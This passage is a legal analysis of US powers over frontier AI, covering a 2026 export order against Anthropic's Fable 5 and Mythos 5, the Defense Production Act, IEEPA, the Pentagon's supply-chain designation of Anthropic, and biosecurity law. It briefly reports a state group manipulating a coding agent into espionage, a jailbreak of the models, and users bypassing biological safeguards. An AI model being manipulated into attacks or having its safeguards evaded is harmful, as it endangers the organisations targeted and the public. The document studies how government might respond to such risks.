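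BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing also counts against the broad reading, because it attached a condition to chip sales. If BIS had been confident in the theory behind the June letter, it could have declared remote use an export instead.

#### The military-intelligence trigger is met

Lutnick wrote that officials saw a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain in the letter what those users would do with them.

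There was some evidence for the risk. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it believed to be Chinese, had manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as the first public report of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale. The 2026 models were much better at finding flaws. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt much of the order but accept that the public record gives this finding a factual basis.

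Critics object to the order's breadth. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries and specific exports, and nobody had previously used it to require a licence for every foreign person. The best reply relies on the word "diversion". A spy service would not open an account in its own name, and a company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities can't tell whom they are acting for.

That reply is fairly convincing for anonymous customers but weak for people whose identity Anthropic knew. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order cut off the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, though Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

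The jailbreak is an odd fit for this trigger because the trigger depends on who uses a model, while the jailbreak concerned what the model would do for anyone. Semafor reported a different worry, that a group linked to China had access to Mythos, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports*. That claim is unconfirmed, but if true, it would support the military-intelligence finding much better than the jailbreak does.

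#### Section 4817 allows interim controls

This ground has no list of countries, so it avoids the problem of breadth. The provision also includes telling a person that they need a licence as an example of an interim control, which means Congress expected Commerce to use letters like this one.

Section 4817 allows interim controls, but only on technology that the government has identified through the section's interagency process, which includes public notice and comment. Nobody had publicly identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which were three days old. A government lawyer could argue that an interim control would be useless if Commerce had to finish consulting first. This is a sensible reading of "interim", but it leaves open who must identify the technology and how.

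#### No further process was necessary

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

Kessler is probably right about section 744.22, which gives the power to BIS and would be of little use in an emergency if three other departments had to sign off first. His answer is harder to defend under section 4817, which has its own interagency process.

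Commerce therefore had one legal ground that allowed a quick procedure but covered only some countries, and another that covered the whole world but required a slower procedure. A court might let the two support each other, but neither comfortably justifies a worldwide control imposed in an evening.

Commerce had a more conventional option. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could define the models of concern by technical features and put them in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Every developer would then know which models needed a licence, and the order would not single out one company. It would still be unclear whether access to a model is an export. Using the emergency law on foreign transactions instead would have raised other difficulties, including a bar on controlling "informational materials".

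### Twelve questions from the House

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Representative Liccardo published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In shortened form, they asked:

1. Was this an "is informed" notice, and which legal authorities did Commerce rely on?
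2. Did Commerce follow the interagency and public notice process in section 4817? If not, why could it skip it?
3. What facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use?
4. Which technical evaluations supported that finding, and who took part in them?
5. Do other public models have the same capability, and did Commerce test them all to the same standard?
6. When, and through what channel, did officials first raise their concerns with the developer?
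7. Did they ask for a voluntary fix first, share the facts and allow time to respond?
8. What criteria would Commerce use to rescind the requirement?
9. What criteria and timetable would it use to restore public access by revising its decision?
10. What criteria and timetable would it use to grant a licence?
11. Who decides whether to restore access?
12. Has any other developer received such a letter, or will one? Would a general control go through public rulemaking?

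The members wanted answers by June 26. Commerce does not appear to have published any, but some have emerged elsewhere. Kessler's testimony largely answers the second question. On the fourth, Kessler said that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job but did not describe what it had found. Politico reported that officials spent a day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, which suggests that the answer to the first part of question 7 is yes.

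The fifth question is the most important for judging fit. If other public models could do the same thing, a foreign intelligence service that lost Fable could have used one of them instead, and the order would have imposed a large burden for little protection. The withdrawal did not settle whether other models could do so, and another developer could not learn from it how strong a model's safeguards must be to avoid a similar letter.

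### A customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada and could no longer use Fable 5. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the case.

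According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argues in its complaint that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency law on foreign transactions. ECRA shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so Legion has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers. The argument about "release" is well suited to this because it concerns what the law covers, and a judge can rule on it without second-guessing a security assessment.

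Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling or dismissal appears to have followed by early December 2026. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer applies. They can make an exception when a defendant has stopped voluntarily and could easily start again, and Lutnick's express right to reimpose the controls would help Legion argue for one. Without that exception, courts may not decide the legal questions until there is another letter.

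### An export power used for model safety

The order's terms did not bar any American from using Fable 5 or its jailbreak. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. If Anthropic had checked passports, it could have kept the model running in the United States, where an American criminal could have used the jailbreak. Better customer records would therefore have made the order less effective as a safety measure.

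The order also restricted people who could have helped. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the model. The British testers lost access, just as a spy would have, because the law applies by nationality, regardless of what a person is doing with the model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied businesses and governments lost a service without warning or contractual remedy.

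William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that over the longer term, strict controls encourage buyers to find other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop those suppliers, as happened with night vision equipment and commercial satellites. He thinks weak controls are no safer, because they let the technology reach hostile states.

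Five weeks after the letter, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a weaker substitute for the Anthropic models, and planned to publish its weights before the end of July. British and American government testers found that it broke through an entire simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In a separate test on 41 recent browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about 20. In mid-2026, withholding American models still denied foreign users stronger hacking capabilities, but an American export order could not make Kimi K3 safer.

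The power's main advantage was speed. Officials heard about the jailbreak on a Thursday, and both models were offline by Friday night. Few regulatory processes could have worked that quickly, and a slow response would have been a serious weakness if the danger had been as great as officials feared.

The power was much less suited to deciding what should happen next. Export law has criteria for judging a customer or a destination, but none for judging whether a model is safe to release, so Anthropic and the government had to negotiate terms. Anthropic's promises included early access for government testers, computing power for joint research, and work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the specific terms remain undisclosed, and that the withdrawal letter gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal before Commerce reimposes the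 controls. The letter also places no duties on other developers.

Other developers have nevertheless received a warning. Members of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward under the voluntary framework of June 2. He replied that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer did not come forward, and that companies now knew this, according to S&P Global. A developer that doubts the legal theory could defy a letter and argue in court that access is not an export, but it would risk criminal penalties. If it complied while it sued, its newest product could be off the market for months, so most companies would probably negotiate even if they expected to win.

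## Emergency, defence production and procurement powers

Export controls depend on a foreign buyer, user or destination. The federal government also has powers over domestic industry, national emergencies and its own purchases, and Congress wrote several of them broadly enough to cover almost any AI company. But Congress meant them for obtaining weapons, sanctioning foreign enemies or buying equipment safely, and some apply only after the president declares an emergency.

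### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure the industrial goods the government needed. Congress renewed only three of the Act's seven original titles in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. One of the titles that expired let the president requisition property, so no president can now use the Act to take over a data centre. Truman did not use the requisition power when he seized the steel mills in 1952, although it was still in force.

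Any power still available under the Act must serve the "national defense", which in 1950 meant military and atomic energy work. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001 (Mehra, 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). Critical infrastructure includes "physical or cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid easily falls within this scope, as does a serious epidemic.

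Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. According to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026), the Trump administration said in October 2026 that it would use DPA funding to increase oil refinery output and lower fuel prices. Because the Act's purpose can be read this broadly, a review should spend more time on what each title lets officials do than on that purpose.

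#### Putting orders first

Title I lets the government give a contract a priority rating, which obliges the supplier to fill it before unrated orders. Ratings are either DO or DX, and DX orders take precedence over DO orders. The president may also "allocate" materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them. Six agencies hold these powers, and BIS administers the regulations.

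During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority ratings to get masks and ventilators made on the government's timetable and to speed up supplies for vaccine development. Nobody has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, according to Bullock and colleagues. They note that official guidance allows both powers to be used in response to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. In an AI emergency, the government could probably use a priority rating to get cloud computing or chips ahead of private customers.

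Title I would be much harder to use against a model. According to Bullock and colleagues, officials could in theory ration chips to companies that meet safety conditions and order the others to put different work ahead of building dangerous models. Either step would use a production power to prevent production, and the pandemic gives no precedent for that.

#### Paying for industrial capacity

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government use grants, loans, loan guarantees and promises to buy to get industry to build capacity it would not build on its own. The president must personally find that the product is essential to national defence and that Title III is the cheapest and quickest way to fix the shortage. In spring 2020 the Defense Department used Title III to award $133 million for masks and $138 million for vaccine supplies. President Biden authorised its use for circuit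 boards and chip packaging in 2023.

The government can attach safety conditions to Defense Production Act (DPA) funding, but a company can avoid them by declining the money. A frontier developer that already raises billions privately may not want it. The size of the DPA fund also limits how much influence officials can gain by offering money.

Titles I and III of the Defense Production Act suit a biological emergency better than an AI one. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on threats from the convergence of biology and AI, has an appendix on the Act and treats industrial supply chains as part of resilience, separately from prevention and detection. The Act is most useful for resilience, because priority ratings and purchase commitments can get vaccines and masks produced once a disease is spreading, but do almost nothing to stop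 someone from designing or making the pathogen.

Some uses of the Act to prepare for emergencies are also disputed. Mehra argues that President Biden exceeded the Act when he used it to fund planning for future pandemics, because those emergencies had not yet happened. This seems too strict, because the Act's definition of national defence includes stockpiling, which makes sense only before an emergency.

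#### Voluntary agreements

Section 708 lets the president approve agreements among competing companies to help provide for national defence. A company that acts under an approved agreement has a legal defence against antitrust suits and prosecutions. AI developers could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards or pause training. Bullock and colleagues think this cooperation could be a voluntary substitute for licensing.

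The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that on June 11, 2026, in a memorandum on munitions and supply chains, President Trump found that current conditions could be "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". This wording matches the finding that section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires, and a president could make a similar finding about AI without declaring an emergency. Section 708 agreements are voluntary, however, so a president could not use them to compel an unwilling company.

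### Reports from AI developers under section 705

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS has mostly used it to survey particular industries. A company that wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual who refuses risks up to a year in prison.

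President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put this power to a new use in October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for very capable general-purpose models that could threaten security. Companies had to report:

- their training and development work, and how they protected it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept the weights safe;
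- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so the order could cover a biological design tool far smaller than a frontier chatbot. By late January 2024, Commerce was requiring reports. In September it proposed a regulation for quarterly reporting, but it had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

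#### Production or restriction?

Critics objected that the Act "is about production… not restriction". Mehra makes the fullest case for this. The Act's statement of policy, its structure and most of its past uses concern getting scarce goods made, and Mehra argues that the information power exists to support that work. Mehra also argues that Biden's order dealt with speculative dangers and with social problems not directly connected to national security, such as discrimination and lost jobs.

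A good reply to the main objection is that a duty to report restricts very little, because a company that sent in its test results could still train and release the model. Section 705 is about information and does not require an emergency. Bullock and colleagues describe both the production argument and the argument that AI presents no national emergency as legally dubious.

The objection about social problems is also weaker than it looks. Mehra quotes broad aims from the opening of the order, but the reporting section required reports for a narrower purpose, which was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. That is fairly close to the Act's concern with supply. Mehra also accepts that most people's idea of national security has probably grown to include cyberattacks on power grids. If so, a study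 of the industry can reasonably cover which companies have models that can carry out such attacks.

Critics have a stronger case against the duration of the reporting duty. Earlier surveys recorded an industry at one moment, but Biden's order required reports "on an ongoing basis". Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that this was unusual in peacetime and raises a concern about executive overreach. They note that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys as an inappropriate intrusion on business owners and workers.

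No court appears to have ruled on these questions before the revocation, which removed Biden's instruction to Commerce but left section 705 unchanged. A later president could therefore revive the reports. A one-off survey about cyber and biological capabilities would be the easiest version to defend.

### Is the Act still in force?

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11 unless Congress extended it again. Most of its powers expire on a fixed date, and Congress has recently been renewing them for months at a time:

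1. On September 30, 2025, most of the powers expired. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from a law firm, identifies priority ratings as probably the most widely felt loss for contractors.
2. In November 2025 Congress revived the powers until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).
3. In December 2025 the annual defence act extended them to September 30, 2026.
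4. On September 2, 2026, the president signed a stopgap funding law, GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. The clause that the U.S. Congress included for the DPA replaces one date with another and changes nothing else.

Four provisions of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They include section 708 and the power to block foreign investments, but not section 705, which had lapsed in October 2025. That month, the president could have approved a safety agreement among AI companies under section 708 but could not have used section 705 to make one of them hand over a test result.

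A lapse can also coincide with a crisis. The Act expired in autumn 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, and remained lapsed until the following August. Mehra recounts that the first President Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions, but an executive order is a poor substitute for a statute if a company is willing to sue.

### Emergency power over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

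The need to declare an emergency is seldom an obstacle to using IEEPA. Bullock and colleagues cite a count in which IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of 71 emergencies. Presidents can also rely on emergencies declared earlier. In 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report transactions that could help train a model useful for malicious cyber activity. It based the proposal on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

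The need for a foreign interest limits what the government can do. A Chinese company's contract with an American cloud provider clearly involves one. If an American company sells a model only to Americans, there may be no foreign interest for the government to act on, and a danger created in California does not come from abroad.

#### Informational materials

Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", trade in information or informational materials. The first Trump administration tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok under IEEPA, but federal courts blocked the ban on this ground (Del Terzo, 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*). In 2024, Congress passed a statute for apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

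A chatbot's answers are much like informational materials, as Legion LegalTech argues in its lawsuit over the June 2026 export order. Model weights are harder to classify because nobody reads them. The exemption would probably cause the most trouble with open-weight models, because anyone can study them.

The Harvard Law Review essay on that order considers whether IEEPA would have been a better basis for it. IEEPA covers services, and American sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so the government would not have had to argue that using a model is an export. The essay still rates IEEPA as shakier overall, partly because of the exemption and partly because the existing emergency over information technology, which President Trump declared in 2019, was designed to keep foreign products out of the United States.

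#### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. The first drug-related tariffs were 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods. Further increases brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent.

In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the six justices who rejected the tariffs reasoned that none of the nine verbs IEEPA uses for what a president may do ordinarily means raising revenue. They argued that if "regulate" included taxing imports, it would also include taxing exports, which the Constitution forbids. They also noted that when Congress lets a president set tariffs, it does so expressly and with limits.

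That reasoning does little to protect an AI company from being cut off from foreign customers. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs, so an order forbidding sales of a model to Chinese firms would be an ordinary sanction, though the informational materials exemption might still block it. The ruling would matter more if the government tried to impose a levy for foreign access.

Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes or foreign affairs from it. Challengers to sanctions and export restrictions can now use these arguments, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*.

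Arguments based on the doctrine may not succeed in a case about foreign users. Three other justices in the majority declined to rely on it, and the three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs or national security. The outcome is harder to predict for an order aimed at an American company's American customers, because the dissenters might see that as domestic regulation.

Del Terzo draws on Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion for a test of whether the president has any constitutional power left to rely on if the statute fails. The president may have some over exports of military technology, but probably has none over an ordinary product sold inside the country, as Truman found when he seized the steel mills.

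A company that wins such a case may still have to obey for months. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### Closing stations and devices

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is more drastic and less likely to be used. Once the president proclaims a war or national emergency, it allows the government to close or take control of radio stations. The same power covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles.

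Computers emit radiation in that range, so the words could arguably cover a data centre, although calling a server a navigational aid strains their meaning. Bullock and colleagues call such a use completely unprecedented and think it unlikely. This power is the only one in the group whose permitted measures plainly include switching the machines off.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government can also influence AI companies as a customer. Under the Procurement Act, the president may set purchasing policies with a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient procurement. Bullock and colleagues think courts would probably uphold an order putting safety terms into every federal AI contract. Such terms could bar a contractor from publishing an advanced model before government review. They could even bar contractors from dealing with companies that rejected the terms.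 Bullock and colleagues consider this last step novel but likely to hold up in court.

In 2026 the government instead used its buying power against a company's own safety limits. Anthropic did not allow the Defense Department to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the DPA or to label it a supply chain risk. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

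Anthropic might have been able to reject a priority order under Title I if the department had carried out its DPA threat. A supplier may reject such an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not accept the supplier's usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply Claude without limits, and the department could have replied that it was ordering the same software. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide the question.

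#### The statutes

The department relied on two similar laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets it exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military and intelligence systems. The law applies when there is a "supply chain risk", defined as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

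The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, applies to agencies across the government and normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first. Challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued on March 9 in both that court and the federal district court in San Francisco.

#### The arguments and the rulings

The government argued that it could not depend on a supplier that claimed a say in military operations. It said that a company that disapproved of a mission might change or disable its model at a critical moment, and that judges should be slow to second-guess the military about that risk. Anthropic replied that it could not alter a model once it was running on the department's classified systems. It also argued that Congress wrote the statute to address hostile infiltration, not open disagreements over contract terms, and that the government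 was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction. She found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech, and she rejected the idea that a company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. She did not require the department to keep buying Claude.

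On April 8 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses. They also agreed to hear the case quickly.

Both rulings concerned interim relief. They conflict less than they seem to, because Judge Lin focused on whether the government had probably broken the law and the appeals court focused on who would suffer more during the case.

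The dispute arises from a mismatch between the trigger for the designation and the facts. If "adversary" means a hostile state or its agents, the designation required evidence that Anthropic was working with one or was open to infiltration. The government's reading would let it treat any supplier that insists on limits as a security risk, which would discourage companies from adding safeguards. The concern behind that reading is sensible, since a military needs to know that its software will keep working. But it could address this by choosing another supplier, without a finding about sabotage.

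### A dangerous model used only at home

Suppose an American company with American investors trains a model that can plan attacks on water systems. It keeps the weights on its own servers, sells access only to customers in the United States, and has no federal contracts or grants. The president has not declared an emergency. Officials want to know what the model can do, and they may want to stop people from using it.

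| Power | Could it require information? | Could it stop the use? |
|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705 | Yes, while the Act is in force | No |
| DPA Title I | Only to administer its orders | Doubtful, and only indirectly |
| DPA Title III | Only if the company wants the money | Only if the company wants the money |
| DPA section 708 | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees |
| IEEPA | No | No |
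| Communications Act section 606(c) | No | Not without a proclaimed emergency, and doubtful even then |
| Procurement terms | Only if the company wants contracts | Only if the company wants contracts |

Section 705 is the only power here that could clearly be used on an unwilling company. Commerce could demand the model's test results and security details. It would learn only what the company had measured or recorded, so if the company had never tested the model against water systems, it might have nothing to report. The maximum fine would be too small to deter a large developer, but its executives might comply to avoid prison.

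Title I might slow the company down by letting the government place a priority order for computing time, to be served before the model's ordinary customers. A company with spare machines could serve both. The Act also limits allocation in the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to national defence. Chips may qualify in a shortage, but software is hard to describe as scarce when anyone with the file can copy it.

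The president could declare an emergency, since no statute defines the term. This would make section 606(c) available but would not remove the main obstacle to using IEEPA, which is that the threat comes from inside the country. If the company later took on a foreign customer, the government might be able to block that customer's access, but American customers could keep theirs.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, accept that emergency powers may be enough to restrict a dangerous model in a true emergency. They conclude that requiring government approval before release, which is meant to prevent the emergency, would need a new statute. In this case, officials alarmed by the section 705 reports could ask the company to withdraw the model and offer antitrust protection if its competitors agreed to do the same. If the company refused, none of these powers would give officials a secure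 basis for ordering it to stop.

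## Pathogen lists and biological weapons law

Two bodies of law on dangerous biology apply inside the United States even when no foreign buyer, declared emergency or federal contract is involved. One requires laboratories to register before they hold certain pathogens and toxins, and the other makes biological weapons a crime. Congress wrote both with physical material in mind, but an AI model can now contribute to a design before any material exists.

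### The Federal Select Agent Program

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Congress passed two statutes the next year. One requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to keep a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and the other requires the Agriculture Department to keep a list of those that could severely threaten animals and plants. The listed pathogens and toxins are called select agents, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and an Agriculture Department inspection service jointly run the select agent programme.

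Under the health statute, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, HHS adds agents to its list by regulation. It must consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist, and it must consult other agencies and scientific experts. HHS must review the list at least every two years.

Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration, with some exemptions, such as for diagnostic laboratories. Under the current regulations, in the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), a certificate covers one site, named agents and specified activities, and lasts up to three years. The Attorney General checks everyone who will have access to the agents. The laboratory needs a written security plan, and officials may inspect it. Violations can bring civil penalties of up to $250,000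 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and unregistered possession can also be a crime.

These duties apply regardless of who funds the research, so the programme is stronger than rules attached to federal grants. The programme is also fairly small. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, 17 per cent of them commercial, and carried out 196 inspections. It had 8,902 active security assessments of individuals and denied access to 18 people. Laboratories reported no thefts.

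The regulations treat some genetic material as a select agent in its own right. They cover material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, certain material that encodes a listed toxin, and genetically modified versions of listed agents. A laboratory therefore can't avoid registration by arguing that its copy is synthetic. But each of these provisions applies only to agents and toxins named on the list.

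Lists can also fail for clerical reasons. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin, a listed toxin, without registration because the criminal statute no longer cross-referenced the part of the regulations that named ricin. Congress corrected the statute the following year.

### An organism that nobody has listed

In 2025 the think tank CSIS counted 63 listed agents and toxins. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that such a list would not cover a new agent produced with a design tool. A laboratory holding a dangerous new organism would have no duty to register it, however contagious it was.

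HHS could add the organism once it knew of it, and could do so through an interim rule that takes effect immediately. It used such a rule in November 2021 to add a class of laboratory-made hybrid coronaviruses. That entry shows that HHS can list a class of organisms before anyone has made every member of it. The usual process is slower. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), the latest revision, which removed five agents in January 2025, followed proposals in 2020 and 2024. Removing an agent is seldom urgent, however.

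The main problem is therefore a lack of information, not speed. HHS has to learn that the organism exists, but nobody has to report an unlisted one. HHS must then judge the organism's effects on people and the available treatments, and there may be no evidence on either for a newly designed organism.

An alternative to listing pathogens by name is to define danger by function, meaning what an organism can do. The statutory criteria for listing are already functional. Officials consider contagiousness and severity, then publish a name so that laboratories don't have to make the same judgement. A functional rule would require laboratories to make that judgement themselves.

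For such a rule to work, the government would have to choose which harmful properties to cover and set a limit for each. It would need a way to predict those properties without making the organism, since making it could be the dangerous step. Researchers would also need someone to give them prompt, binding answers in doubtful cases. HHS already rules on written requests to exempt weakened strains, so it has some experience with case-by-case decisions.

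Functional categories can be vague, which is a serious drawback. The July 2026 federal policy on high-risk research relies partly on one such category, "dangerous gain of function". Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Vagueness would be harder to defend in a registration law, where a wrong guess about what the law covers could lead to prosecution.

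A compromise would be to keep the list for registration but also require laboratories to notify HHS of any unlisted organism that seems to meet the listing criteria, and to keep it secure until HHS decided. This would probably need an act of Congress, because the statute's powers over possession and transfer apply only to "listed agents and toxins".

The statute requires HHS to set safeguards that keep terrorists from getting "such agents and toxins", and Bullock and colleagues consider whether this could support licensing of AI models that might help someone make them. They think HHS might be able to oversee specialised biological models but lacks the expertise for frontier models in general. They expect that courts would reject a licensing system based on this provision alone. Even if a court accepted one, the phrase "such agents and toxins" would still limit the safeguards to listed agents,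 so licensing would do little about pathogens that are not on the list.

### The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act

The criminal ban has no such list. Congress passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act in 1990 to implement the Biological Weapons Convention and protect the country from biological terrorism. Its main offence is in section 175 of the federal criminal code, the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022). For the basic offence, prosecutors must prove that:

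- the defendant developed, produced, stockpiled, transferred, acquired, retained or possessed something;
- it was a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system;
- the defendant acted knowingly;
- it was "for use as a weapon", a phrase that includes any purpose other than protection, genuine research or another peaceful aim.

The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The same penalty applies to anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization" to do these things, or who attempts, threatens or conspires to do them. In October 2001, Congress added a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify.

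A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, reproduced with *Seizure, forfeiture, and destruction*, defines a biological agent by its effects. The term covers any microorganism or infectious substance capable of causing death or disease in a living thing, and any "bioengineered or synthesized component" with that capability. This definition would cover a newly designed pathogen as soon as somebody made it, but it is broad enough that it would also cover the viruses that cause the common cold.

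A criminal law can use such a broad definition because the defendant's purpose separates a weapon from a research sample. A registration system with the same definition would cover a large share of the country's biology laboratories. Courts may still narrow a broad weapons law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the similarly broad chemical weapons statute did not apply to a local crime in which a woman spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car and mailbox.

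The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls American biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. That is a fair description of the Select Agent Program when an organism is unlisted, but it is too strong for the criminal law, which covers unlisted organisms even though it gives officials no routine way to find them.

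#### The user of a design tool

A person who uses a design tool intending to make a weapon is the easiest to prosecute. A file describing an organism is not a biological agent, so if the organism doesn't yet exist, prosecutors would probably charge an attempt or a conspiracy. An attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime, and a defendant could argue that work on a computer was only preparation. Evidence that the person had also sought materials or a laboratory would greatly strengthen the case.

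Without a hostile purpose, the same work is generally lawful. The Act came with a statement that Congress did not intend to restrict peaceful research. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed biological safeguards on its models. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim they intended harm. If they were doing genuine research, they did not commit this crime, though they may have broken the company's terms.

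#### The developer and the publisher

Neither the developer who trains a tool nor the website that publishes it has a biological agent, so the most relevant part of the law is its wording on assisting others. Bullock and colleagues note the argument that releasing a useful model could amount to knowing assistance, but doubt that courts would accept it. Developers know that someone might misuse almost any powerful tool, which is very different from knowing that a particular group is using it to build a weapon.

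The clause also applies only to helping a foreign state or an organisation, not a person acting alone. General criminal law mostly covers that case, because anyone who intentionally helps another person commit a federal crime can be guilty of it too. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers some distribution of information about making weapons of mass destruction. It applies to publishing such information to the general public only if the publisher intends somebody to use it for a violent federal crime.

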